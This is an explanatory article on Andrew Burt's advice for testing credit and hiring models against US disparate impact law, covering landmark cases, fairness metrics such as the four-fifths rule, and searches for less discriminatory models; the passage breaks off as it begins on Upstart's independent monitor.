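# Andrew Burt on fighting algorithmic discrimination under existing US law

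## What did Burt advise, and which laws did he rely on?

In his August 2020 Harvard Business Review article, *How to Fight Discrimination in AI*, the lawyer Andrew Burt advised companies not to wait for AI-specific rules. Older anti-discrimination statutes, he argued, already gave them workable standards for testing a model and for defending their choice of it. Algorithmic discrimination happens when a computer model puts people at an unfair disadvantage because of race, sex or a similar trait. For example, a credit model might reject Black applicants who would have repaid, or a hiring screen might favor men for no reason connected with the job. The United States has no general federal statute written for this problem, but its anti-discrimination laws from the 1960s and 1970s cover decisions about jobs, homes and loans whether a person or software makes them.

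Burt was then managing partner of bnh.ai, a small Washington law firm that worked only on AI and analytics, and chief legal officer of the data company Immuta. Vanian (2021) profiled the firm for Fortune in *Why this law firm only works on artificial intelligence* and named the data scientist Patrick Hall as Burt's co-founder. Burt later ran Luminos.Law, now the AI division of the law firm ZwillGen. He is also chief executive of Luminos.AI, an AI governance software company, according to his ZwillGen staff biography, *Andrew Burt*. He has therefore sold both legal services and software for the kind of testing he recommends.

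### The argument of the 2020 article

Burt complained that companies had spent heavily on "responsible AI", yet their data scientists and lawyers still did not know how to handle fairness day to day. He thought the law could help because it already distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected trait, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. Disparate impact requires no intent. It occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face causes unjustified harm to a protected class, which is a group defined by such a trait. Burt thought companies could best avoid disparate treatment by keeping race and sex out of a model's inputs. Disparate impact is much harder to avoid because other inputs can act as proxies for those traits.

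A proxy is a neutral-looking variable that carries information about a protected trait. Burt's example is home ownership. White Americans own homes at much higher rates than Black Americans, partly as a legacy of segregation, so a lender that asks whether an applicant owns a home learns something about the applicant's race, even if the application has no question about race. Removing the home ownership question may not help much, because ZIP code, years at the current address and savings carry some of the same information, and a model trained on thousands of past loans can pick it up from the combination. Several of those variables also help predict whether the applicant will repay. Burt admits that finding out which variables, if any, operate independently of race can take painstaking work.

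The line between disparate treatment and disparate impact is a bit less clean than this suggests. A Stanford AI Lab blog post explaining discrimination law to machine learning researchers classifies the use of "strong proxies" as disparate treatment. The two accounts are consistent if the classification depends on motive. A lender discriminates on purpose if it uses home ownership to keep Black applicants out, but not if its reason is that owners default less often. In the second case, it may still face a disparate impact claim.

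Burt adds that even if proxies were removed, people would still disagree about what a fair outcome is. He counts nearly two dozen definitions of fairness, some of them incompatible. For example, suppose 80 out of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan, and 50 out of 100 in another, and a lender had a perfect model that approved exactly those 130 people. The model would meet one reasonable definition of fairness, because everyone who would repay gets a loan, whichever group they belong to. But the approval rates are 80% and 50%, so it would fail another definition, which requires equal approval rates. To equalize them, the lender would have to refuse reliable borrowers in the first group or lend to people in the second who will default. Those extra loans may not help the people who get them. Burt cites work by Google AI researchers in which easier loans for disadvantaged groups led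 to more defaults and lowered those groups' credit scores overall.

Burt argues that a company can decide what to aim for without first settling the philosophical debate over fairness. In the article, which also circulated as Harvard Business Review's *How to Ensure Your AI Doesn't Discriminate*, he says that whether a disparity exists is only part of what matters under existing law. A regulated company must also be able to show how it tried to measure and reduce the disparity, and why, in good faith, it chose the model it deployed. It can be liable if a fairer method would have met the same objectives.

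This is a sensible reading of how a company wins or loses such a case, but it is a lawyer's interpretation. The disparate impact section of the employment statute, for example, doesn't require companies to document anything. Records matter because companies need them to prove their case in court. The phrase "good faith" also needs care, because the Supreme Court held half a century ago that good intentions do not excuse a practice with an unjustified disparate impact.

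### Where the disparate impact rule came from

That holding came in an employment case. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex and national origin, and it binds most employers with at least 15 employees. Congress did not specify in 1964 whether a neutral rule could count as discrimination. *The Origins of Disparate Impact and How it Works*, a history by the advocacy group the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, gives much of the credit for the answer to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. EEOC officials saw Southern companies adopt written ability tests just as open discrimination became illegal. In guidance from 1966 and 1970, they took the position that a test had to measure something the particular job required.

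The U.S. Supreme Court agreed with them in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power ran a generating station in Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 it employed Black workers only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other operating departments. Then it stopped openly restricting Black workers to Labor and began to require a high school diploma for transfer out of that department. On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it added two aptitude tests for new employees who wanted to work outside Labor.

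Neither requirement mentioned race, but in the 1960 census 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In another case, where an employer used a set of tests that included the same two, 58% of white test-takers passed, compared with 6% of Black test-takers. The diploma was a strong proxy, in Burt's sense, because the state had sent Black children to inferior segregated schools.

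Duke Power had never seriously studied whether either requirement predicted good work. A vice president testified that the company had expected them to improve the workforce in general. White employees hired before the diploma rule continued to do their jobs well and win promotions without a diploma. The lower courts had found no intention to discriminate, and the justices did not disturb that finding. The company was paying two thirds of the tuition for workers who went back to finish high school. The justices still ruled against it unanimously. Chief Justice Burger wrote that if a requirement shuts out Black workers, the employer must show that it relates to job performance: "The touchstone is business necessity." He also wrote that nobody is entitled to a job merely for belonging to a minority, and that employers may use tests as long as they measure fitness for the work. The case would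 look much the same today if an employer replaced the diploma with a score bought from a software vendor, on a hunch that it would improve the workforce.

The Court set out the order of proof for disparate impact claims in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). It made these claims harder to win in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), and Congress responded in 1991 by writing disparate impact into Title VII. Under the text reproduced in EEOC's *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, the meaning of "alternative employment practice" still depends on the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*.

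Another clause of the 1991 amendment matters more for machine learning. A plaintiff normally has to identify the particular practice that causes the harm. But if she can show that the elements of a decision process "are not capable of separation for analysis", she may challenge the whole process as one practice. A model with hundreds of interacting inputs seems to fit that description.

In practice the rule has reached a wide range of screens. Among the settlements that the Stanford post lists are $6 million from the retailer Dollar General, over a criminal background check that excluded Black applicants at a higher rate, and $3.2 million from the railroad CSX Transportation, over strength tests that excluded women. (A settlement is not a finding of liability, of course, but companies do not hand over such sums for a theory they expect to beat easily.)

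The Fair Housing Act bans discrimination in the sale, rental and financing of housing. Congress passed it in 1968, shortly after the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr., and it now covers race, color, religion, national origin, sex, disability and familial status. The U.S. Supreme Court did not confirm that the Act allows disparate impact claims until *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A Texas nonprofit had sued the state agency that distributes tax credits for low-income housing, alleging that the agency's choices kept neighborhoods segregated. The vote was five to four, according to the legal news site SCOTUSblog.

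The Court tightly limited these claims, though. Justice Kennedy's majority opinion, quoted in the Stanford post, warned that defendants should not be "held liable for racial disparities they did not create". The case also involved a dispute about who has to prove what. While it was on appeal, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) issued a rule on the subject. According to Venable (2015), a law firm's note on the decision, the core of the rule is that once the plaintiff has shown a disparity, the defendant must prove that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. The trial judge had gone further and made the Texas agency prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed. The appeals court held, in light of the new rule, that this was a mistake.

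The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 bans discrimination in all lending, including credit cards, business loans and mortgages. Its protected traits include race, religion, sex, national origin, age and marital status. The statute's text has no disparate impact test. That test, which lawyers call the "effects test", came from Regulation B, the federal regulation that implements the Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) quoted the regulation's official commentary, in the form it still had in 2020, in a bulletin to lenders. Under that commentary, a creditor's neutral practice could be illegal if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, unless the practice met a legitimate business need and the creditor had no reasonable way to meet that need "as well" with a smaller disparity.

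Burt treats the three statutes as equally secure, although the legal support for disparate impact claims was stronger under some than others. Congress had written the employment rule into law, and the Supreme Court had upheld the housing rule. The lending rule rested on a regulation, congressional committee reports from 1976, and court decisions that had mostly assumed such claims were allowed without deciding the question. Burt mentioned that HUD was trying to roll back some of its standards, but not that the CFPB was inviting comments on disparate impact that same year. The CFPB dropped the effects test in a 2026 final rule. Morenoff (2026), a critic of disparate impact, reports that in a June 2026 opinion the Justice Department found constitutional fault with the Title VII version too.

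### One loan model in three steps

The test is much the same under all three statutes. The U.S. Supreme Court summarized the employment version in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 decision on firefighters' promotions. The plaintiff first shows that a practice disproportionately harms a protected class. The defendant may then show that the practice serves a real business need. If the defendant does so, the plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice or model that serves the same need with a smaller disparity.

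Take an invented lender that uses a model to decide on personal loans, with home ownership among the inputs. This is credit, so ECOA applies, and the law here is the law as Burt found it in 2020. (If the loans were mortgages, the Fair Housing Act would apply as well.)

In the first step, the plaintiff has to show a disparity and prove that the practice she is challenging caused it. The model approves 600 of 1,000 white applicants and 400 of 1,000 Black applicants, a gap of 200 loans. Suppose her expert removes the home ownership input, retrains the model, keeps the total number of approvals the same, and gets 560 and 440. The gap has shrunk to 120, so home ownership accounts for 80 of the 200 loans. Had the figures stayed at 600 and 400, a claim against that one input would have failed, though a claim against the model as a whole might have survived. If loan officers can overrule the model's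 score, the plaintiff also has to work out how much of the gap comes from the model and how much from the officers. The Stanford post raises the same problem about biased recruiters who use a hiring model.

**Second, the lender must show a business need** for considering home ownership. It can't just assert that owners are more responsible people, which is the kind of unsupported claim Duke Power's vice president made. It needs evidence, probably from its own past loans, that owners default less often than renters with the same income and debts, and that the model predicts defaults less well without this variable. Avoiding bad loans is an undisputed legitimate aim, but the defense fails if owners are no less likely to default once the lender accounts for income and debts. Old data can also mislead, because a lender whose officers seldom approved Black renters has few records of how Black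 renters repay.

Suppose the lender has the evidence. In the third step, the plaintiff's expert offers an alternative model that replaces home ownership with twelve months of rent and utility payments. It predicts default just as accurately while approving 530 white and 470 Black applicants. The lender could have met its need "as well" with less disparity, so it loses under the Regulation B commentary. If the new model approved noticeably more bad loans, the lender would probably keep the old one. The outcome depends heavily on what "as well" means, and the commentary did not set a numerical threshold for it.

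Under Title VII, a plaintiff must also show that the employer "refuses" to adopt the alternative. When the practice is a model, it is unclear whether an employer can refuse an alternative that nobody has yet proposed, and a cautious company would not want to rely on the answer. Duke Power's critics had to think up a better way of choosing workers, but a plaintiff's expert with the lender's data can use a computer to generate hundreds of candidate models. A company that never searched for a fairer model will find it hard to explain why the expert found one so quickly.

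### Burt's other advice to managers

Burt was making the same general case elsewhere at the time, arguing that the liability already exists and that companies should prepare before something goes wrong. O'Reilly's *What to Do When AI Fails* (2020), which he wrote with Hall, counts at least 1,200 public reports of AI incidents and defines an incident as any behavior by a model that could cause harm, with or without an attacker. The legal threat it describes comes mostly from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which penalizes companies for failing to keep reasonable security, and from laws that require firms to report data breaches. It recommends keeping an inventory of every AI system, monitoring the systems, documenting them thoroughly, and involving lawyers from the start. Hall and Burt repeated the warning in Cyber Defense Magazine, where they wrote that many organizations were running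 AI with no plan for its failures.

In April 2021 Burt published another Harvard Business Review article, *New AI Regulations Are Coming. Is Your Organization Ready?* Within a few weeks, five US financial regulators had asked how banks used AI, the FTC had published guidance on fairness, and the European Commission had proposed a law with fines of up to 6% of a company's annual revenue. Burt again advised companies not to wait. His 2020 advice had relied on old statutes, but this time he relied on what the current and proposed rules had in common, beginning with a duty to assess a system's risks and document how the company had reduced them. According to a summary by the software vendor Monitaur, he also wanted companies to audit their models' decisions more often, and more rigorously where the risk was higher.

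Of these pieces, the one on discrimination gives a manager the most concrete guidance, because a company can look up what happened to an employer that required diplomas without checking whether they mattered to the job. In 2020 there was no similar precedent for how a court would treat a tumor classifier whose accuracy had drifted, the kind of case raised in the O'Reilly article.

Companies still needed people who could carry out the discrimination article's advice. Burt told Vanian that the gap between lawyers and data scientists was "really, really deep", with each side intimidated by the other's jargon. Among other things, he wanted them to decide together how to divide up the people in a dataset so that a company could check its model against the fairness rules.

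## How can a company tell whether a model has a disparate impact?

The first step of a disparate impact claim is mostly arithmetic, which a company can do on its own data before it deploys the model. Burt's 2020 article names three measures: the adverse impact ratio, the standardized mean difference and the marginal effect. Courts usually also want a test of statistical significance, and its result can conflict with the adverse impact ratio.

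### Three measures and a significance test

Suppose a lender's model approves 400 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 300 of 1,000 in group B. The adverse impact ratio is the disadvantaged group's approval rate divided by the advantaged group's:

adverse impact ratio = rate B / rate A = 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

The marginal effect, in its simplest form, is the gap between the two rates:

marginal effect = rate A − rate B = 0.40 − 0.30 = 10 percentage points

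The standardized mean difference compares the scores behind the decisions:

standardized mean difference = (mean score A − mean score B) / standard deviation of the scores

If scores average 650 in group A and 620 in group B, with a standard deviation of 60, the standardized mean difference is 0.5. By a common convention in statistics, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

The scores are worth checking because the ratio depends heavily on where the lender sets its cutoff. Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, with group B's curve half a standard deviation lower. A lenient lender might approve 97.7% of group A and 93.3% of group B, a ratio of 0.95. A strict lender with the same model might approve 15.9% and 6.7%, a ratio of 0.42. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, point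 out that a company could choose its cutoff to equalize selection rates while its ranking still strongly favored one group. The disparity would then return if a manager later picked from the top of that ranking.

Gill, Hall and colleagues (2020), in *A Responsible Machine Learning Workflow with Focus on Interpretable Models*, report all three measures for a model trained on real mortgage records. Between Black and white borrowers, the ratio was 0.776, the marginal effect 18.3 points and the standardized mean difference 0.628. The first two figures imply that about 82% of white borrowers and 63% of Black borrowers got the favorable prediction. Between women and men, the figures were 0.948, 4.1 points and 0.084, so by all three measures the racial gap is the serious one here.

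Analysts often estimate the marginal effect with a regression, which compares people who share other characteristics, and the result can depend on which characteristics they choose. In the earlier example, the 400 and 300 approvals could come from a model that approves 60% of homeowners and 20% of renters, whatever their group, if half of group A but only a quarter of group B own homes. An analyst who compares owners with owners and renters with renters would then find no gap between the groups.

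Statisticians call this included-variable bias. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) covers both it and the opposite mistake, leaving out something that would properly explain the gap. The economists Polek and Sandy, in *The Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, advise controlling only for factors with a plausible business justification. That is sensible, but the two sides will then argue about business need when they should still be measuring the disparity.

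Even a 10-point gap might be luck. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, use a standard test for this:

z = (rate A − rate B) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/nA + 1/nB) ]

Here p is the approval rate for both groups together, and nA and nB are the numbers of applicants in each group. If group membership made no difference to approval, chance would produce a z above 1.96 or below -1.96 about 5% of the time. In the example, p is 0.35, the denominator is 0.0213, and z is 4.7. Courts also accept related tests, such as Fisher's exact test and the chi-squared test, with cutoffs of 10%, 5% or 1%.

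| Approved in group B | Approved in group A | Adverse impact ratio | Marginal effect | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 0.75 | 10 points | 4.7 |
| 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0.75 | 10 points | 0.7 |
| 9,000 of 10,000 | 9,200 of 10,000 | 0.98 | 2 points | 4.9 |

The lender with 20 applicants in each group has the same ratio as the lender with 1,000, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about half the time. If the lender with 20 had approved one more person in group B and one fewer in group A, its approval rates would be equal. The lender with 10,000 applicants in each group has a ratio close to 1, but its two-point gap is almost certainly not due to chance.

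The tests disagree because the ratio measures only the size of the gap, while z also depends on the number of applicants. If the rates stay the same, 50 times as many applicants make z about seven times larger (the square root of 50). At rates of 40% and 30%, a lender needs roughly 175 applicants in each group before z reaches 1.96. With many thousands of applicants, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant, which is why *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023), a hiring study, relies on the ratio.

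The company also has to decide which applicants to count together. Bommasani and colleagues analyzed about 4.2 million applications scored by models from one vendor, pymetrics, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But US enforcement agencies assess adverse impact job by job. When Bommasani and colleagues did the same, 10.6% of the positions with enough data had both a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a gap that was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. An employer that buys a hiring model can't learn much about its own vacancies from the vendor's overall figures.

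### The four-fifths rule

The 80% threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal agencies issued in 1978. Under the Guidelines, the agencies generally treated a ratio below four-fifths as "evidence of adverse impact". Such evidence is only the first step of a case, so Burt's article goes too far when it describes a ratio below 80% as evidence of discrimination.

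The agencies wanted a practical way to decide which employers to look at more closely, and they said the rule was not meant to resolve individual complaints. A gap smaller than the rule's threshold could still count if it was statistically and practically significant, and a larger one might not if there were few applicants.

The Supreme Court remarked in 1988 that the four-fifths rule had not provided "more than a rule of thumb for the courts". In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a case about a police drug test, a federal appeals court called the rule a helpful benchmark in some circumstances but not generally decisive. Raghavan and Kim conclude from these and other cases that a ratio below four-fifths is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact.

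Many computer scientists still mistake the four-fifths rule for the law itself. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2024), Watkins and Chen complained that researchers were treating one part of the doctrine as the whole. Two years later, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) still called the rule the "dominant legal test" for adverse impact.

Burt and Hall helped write a more careful account, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), which is guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. According to its legal section, regulators and courts have no uniform way of measuring illegal bias across lending, housing and employment. Some federal appeals courts require plaintiffs to prove practical significance,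 meaning that the gap is large enough to matter, in addition to statistical significance. Others have expressly rejected that requirement. If the two-point gap in the table came from an employer's hiring test, the outcome of this part of the case might depend on where the plaintiff sued.

Schwartz and colleagues also warn that comparing groups can miss discrimination against people with disabilities. Claims under the Americans with Disabilities Act often concern "screen out", which occurs when an individual's disability causes them to do badly on an assessment and lose a job opportunity. For example, applicants with disabilities might, as a group, pass a timed typing game as often as everyone else, so an adverse impact ratio would not reveal a problem. An applicant who fails because of a hand tremor may still have a claim, and the employer may have to offer her another way to show what she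 can do.

### The rule as a target for model builders

Courts apply these tests to decisions that a company has already made. Raghavan and Kim worry more about developers who use the four-fifths rule as a design target and look for the most accurate model whose ratio of selection rates stays above 0.8. A model that picks people at random would meet this target. So would a model that selects 90% of white applicants and 73% of Black applicants, a gap of 17 percentage points. A model that selects 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants would fail with a gap of half a percentage point, though it is far from obvious that it does more harm.

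The result also depends on the test data. A developer can raise a group's measured selection rate by adding well-qualified members of that group to the dataset, or use a dataset so small that no gap is statistically significant. Neither changes the model's effect on real applicants. Even an honest developer has to guess who will apply, and a model that passes when tested on applicants in New York may fail with those in Atlanta.

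A lending experiment in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) shows how a ratio can improve for bad reasons. The model predicted which business borrowers would default. After an adjustment meant to make it fairer, the ratio between partnerships and corporations moved from 0.653 to 1.042, close to parity. But an auditor who looked only at the ratio would have missed that the share of borrowers the model expected to default had risen from about 2% to between 16% and 19% for every type of business, when only 5% actually defaulted.

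Raghavan and Kim don't want to abolish comparisons of selection rates, which have the advantage of not depending on the outcomes in the training data. If managers gave women unfairly low performance reviews, a model that predicts those reviews perfectly will look accurate, but comparing selection rates will still reveal the gap.

They also want developers to run other tests, such as checking whether a given score corresponds to the same outcomes in each group and whether predictions are equally accurate for each. Developers should run these tests before deployment, while they have a dataset with known outcomes. Afterwards, the company never finds out how the applicants it rejected would have done.

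Burt has in effect replied to this criticism. He told IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, about his company's software and said of legal thresholds that "this is not the ceiling, it's the floor". He explained that a company should at least test against them and can then add methods from current research. The software, Luminos' *Bias Calculator*, reports its results in color-coded tables with plain English descriptions, and customers can add their own tests.

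This is a fair answer to the complaint that the legal tests are crude, since a company can run them and better ones too. It does less to address incentives, because a company that passes the legal tests has made it hard for a plaintiff to start a case and may see no reason to spend money on looking further. Luminos also advertises "clear thresholds" that let customers see where their models create liability, which is hard to reconcile with the NIST section's description of the law as having no uniform test.

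### Should the model know an applicant's race or sex?

The pymetrics study shows that following Burt's advice to keep protected traits out of a model's inputs does not reliably prevent disparate impact. The models scored people on how they played online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. The games did not overtly contain demographic information, and the vendor tried to remove bias from each model it built. Bommasani and colleagues still found adverse impact.

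A model without these inputs may also turn out to be fine. When Apple launched a credit card in 2019, some women complained that they got smaller credit lines than their husbands. As Polek and Sandy recount, the algorithm used by the issuing bank, Goldman Sachs, did not take sex or marital status as an input. New York's financial regulator reviewed the lending data and found no evidence of deliberate discrimination or of disparate impact. The regulator had to review the data because the absence of those inputs could rule out only the most direct kind of discrimination.

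Such a review requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to. Race was missing for about 60% of the pymetrics applicants. US lenders face restrictions on collecting race and sex data for loans other than mortgages, so they often estimate race, commonly from surnames and addresses.

Estimates of applicants' race can make a model look fairer than it is. In a test on credit approvals in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025), the true ratio of Black to white approval rates was 86.9%. The standard methods all overestimated it, and the worst had a typical error of 10.6 percentage points, enough to make the ratio look like about 97.5%. A better method cut the error to 2.2 points. A lender that sees a ratio close to 1 should therefore check how it estimated race before trusting the result.

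Researchers disagree about what is lost by withholding a trait from the model itself. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) simulated lending and found that leaving the trait out gave the best balance of fairness and profit under every weighting tried. Meursault and co-authors, in a working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, see benefits in considering sensitive attributes explicitly. They examined separate approval thresholds for low- and moderate-income neighborhoods and for other areas. These narrowed the gap between the two kinds of area, but the lender also accepted more people who went on to default. More sophisticated models made this trade-off less severe.

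A US company that set separate thresholds by race would risk a disparate treatment claim, so the law probably rules out that option for most companies. The practical course is to keep race and sex out of the deployed model but hold data on them, or careful estimates, separately for testing.

### The Google lending simulation

Burt's description of the Google research on easier loans matches a simulation in *Fairness is not static* (D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020). Srinivasan (2020) explained it for a wider audience in *ML-fairness-gym*, a post on Google's research blog. D'Amour and colleagues took a simple lending model from *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, which had covered only short-term effects, and ran it over many rounds.

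The simulation has a bank and two groups of borrowers, one of which starts with lower credit scores. The bank sets a minimum score for a loan. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's score, and defaulting lowers it. The researchers compared a bank that only maximized profit with one that also had to lend to the same share of creditworthy applicants in each group, a rule they call equality of opportunity.

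The bank with the fairness rule sometimes accepted lower scores from the disadvantaged group. More of those borrowers defaulted, and the gap in credit scores between the groups grew wider than it did under the profit-maximizing bank. Burt reported these results but not that the disadvantaged group also received significantly more loans. Srinivasan notes that one could call the group better or worse off depending on whether one counts loans or credit scores. The simulation had no real borrowers, and its bank was not following the four-fifths rule, so it is weak evidence about what would happen to a lender that tried to comply with US law. Later results are more encouraging for fairness rules that look ahead. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) presents a method that kept simulated lending fair over time, where rules applied one round at a time did not.

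Srinivasan also found that although the bank treated creditworthy applicants in both groups equally in each round, the totals over the whole simulation were unequal. This finding gets less attention but matters more for a company that tests its models every year, because the same thing can happen with approval rates. Suppose a lender approves 80% of each group in a good year, when 1,000 people from group A and 200 from group B apply. The next year it approves 40% of each group, and the numbers of applicants are reversed. Its adverse impact ratio is 1 in both years. Over the two years combined, however, it approved 880 of 1,200 applicants from group A and 560 of 1,200 from group B, a ratio of 0.64.

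## How does a company look for a fairer model, and what should it record?

In his Harvard Business Review article, Burt says a company must document every attempt to measure and reduce disparate impact, and must have a good-faith justification for the model it deploys. To do either convincingly, the company needs to have looked for a fairer model, which in practice means training more models and comparing them.

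### The search

Before training any models, the company should write down what the model is for and how much accuracy the company would give up for a smaller disparity, because someone who has already seen the results can pick a tolerance that excludes an inconvenient model. US law doesn't set a specific tolerance. According to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), a paper on discrimination and consumer protection law, some lenders accept an alternative within one or two percentage points of the current model. Others accept one within the current model's margin of error, or one that performs better than an earlier version of their system.

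The company then generates alternative models. The traditional method, called "drop-one", is to drop one variable, retrain the model and measure how the disparity changes. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators in US lending, and most reported drop-one as the main method. One engineer told them it no longer works, which is plausible for a model with hundreds of inputs, because other proxies remain after one is dropped. A few lenders train thousands of candidate models instead.

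There is plenty to vary besides the list of inputs. A developer can change the model's settings, such as the depth of its decision trees, or give some past borrowers more weight in the training data. She can also change what the training program tries to minimize:

training objective = prediction error + λ × disparity

With λ at zero, this produces an ordinary model. As she raises λ, the program allows more prediction error to get a smaller gap between groups. Training requires data on race to calculate the disparity, but the finished model does not take race as an input.

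Next, the company compares the candidates on data it kept out of training. Suppose the invented lender from earlier has held back the records of 10,000 past borrowers, 8,400 white and 1,600 Black, and has set a tolerance of one percentage point.

| Model | Accuracy | White borrowers approved | Black borrowers approved | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: current model | 88.0% | 90% | 69% | 0.77 |
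| B: rent payments replace home ownership | 87.7% | 89% | 75% | 0.84 |
| C: large λ in training | 86.1% | 88% | 82% | 0.93 |

Model B makes 30 more mistakes than A in 10,000 decisions, and Model C makes 190 more. The lender chooses B and records that C exceeded the tolerance. With a tolerance of two percentage points, C would have qualified, and the lender would have had to explain why it rejected C. The lender should also check what kind of mistakes B makes, because a bad loan usually costs more than a missed good one, but accuracy counts both equally.

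If the lender had tried 500 models, the best one's score would be partly due to luck, so the lender should test that model on a new set of borrowers. The lender also has to decide when to stop searching. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* addresses that question, and a statistical guarantee on it would be stronger evidence of good faith than a count of the models tried alone.

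### Why alternatives usually exist

In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue that when a model has a disparate impact, there is almost always an equally accurate model with less disparate impact. They base this on model multiplicity, the existence of many models that are nearly equally accurate but treat individuals and groups differently.

Suppose there are ten applicants, and the best achievable model is wrong about one of them. Ten different models could be equally accurate, each wrong about a different person. If five applicants are men and five are women, and the mistake is to refuse someone who would repay, then five of the models wrongly refuse a woman and five wrongly refuse a man. A developer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer one model to another, and will probably keep the first one her software finds. This argument applies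 only to models that make mistakes, as those used by lenders and employers do.

Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, tested the idea on data. Their method searches among linear models, which add up weighted inputs and approve anyone whose total clears a cutoff. It solves this problem:

minimize the gap between groups, subject to FNR(new) ≤ FNR(current) and FPR(new) ≤ FPR(current)

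FNR is the share of good borrowers the model refuses, and FPR is the share of defaulters it accepts. In the experiments by Gillis and colleagues, the gap is the difference in FNR between two groups. Most fairness software replaces counts of these mistakes with smooth approximations that are easier to optimize. Gillis and colleagues count every mistake exactly and use an integer-programming solver, which can rule out whole families of models without training each one. Their method can therefore prove that no better linear model exists for a given dataset, which would be useful to a lender that says it had no alternative.

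They ran 18 audits, using three public datasets, two types of baseline model and three sets of lending conditions. The method found an alternative in every audit. In one audit of FICO credit data, it reduced the gap between people with thin credit files and everyone else from 13.9 to 3.3 percentage points. A thin file is not a protected trait, but lenders sometimes use it as a stand-in for one. On new data, the alternatives still narrowed the gap in 15 of the 18 audits.

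The error rates held up much less well. On the fresh data, 15 of the 18 alternatives accepted a larger share of defaulters than the original model did. The worst case was a German dataset, where the share rose from 21% to 62%. Only two of the 18 narrowed the gap without raising either error rate. The German dataset has only 1,000 people, and a lender with millions of records should do better. Still, if a plaintiff produced an alternative like these, the lender could fairly reply that the alternative stops meeting the business need on new applicants. Gillis and colleagues advise lenders to treat a discovered alternative as a reason to rebuild their model, and not to deploy the alternative as it stands.

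### Who has to search?

Black, Koepke and colleagues want the law to require companies to search for fairer models. Developers already compare candidate models, and they have the data and computing power. A rejected applicant usually has neither, and may not know that a disparity exists. In the second step of a disparate impact case, the company has to justify its model. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), a shorter version of their paper, argues that it makes little sense to call a model "necessary" when a reasonable effort would have found a fairer one that was equally accurate. Federal appeals courts in the 1970s sometimes reasoned this way about employers.

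Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that a company would only have to show it had made a reasonable search for a fairer model, not prove that none exists. More would be expected of it where the disparity is severe or the search is cheap. That seems a workable standard. But they acknowledge that no court has yet ruled on such a duty, and in the usual order of proof the plaintiff has to produce the alternative at the third step.

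Burt therefore overstates the general law by using the word "mandate". An employer does not break the disparate impact rule merely by failing to search for a fairer model. Courts have had little chance to decide the question because, as Gillis and colleagues point out, lending cases rarely reach the third step and regulators' cases typically settle first.

Burt is closer to being right about banks. The EEOC mostly waits for complaints, but bank regulators send examiners to inspect a lender whether or not anyone has complained. A lawyer at one lender told Black and colleagues that regulators "expect us to be searching for less discriminatory alternatives and documenting our searches". The lawyer added that the firm did so more to avoid an unpleasant examination than out of fear of a lawsuit. In 2023, before the CFPB dropped the effects test, a senior official there publicly called rigorous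 searches a critical part of compliance. Under the 1978 Uniform Guidelines, employers were also supposed to investigate alternatives when they validated a test, but no examiner came to check.

Even examiners did not give lenders a number or a required method. One lender in the interviews searched for a fairer model until it could argue it could not have done better. Another often skipped statistical testing for models built on ordinary credit data because it was confident it could justify them as common practice.

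### Upstart and the price of fairness

The most detailed public account of a lender's search for a fairer model concerns Upstart, an online lending platform whose model considers unusual data, including borrowers' education. In 2020 the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center objected that using such data could disadvantage borrowers of color. They and Upstart agreed to let a law firm, Relman Colfax, examine the model as an independent monitor.

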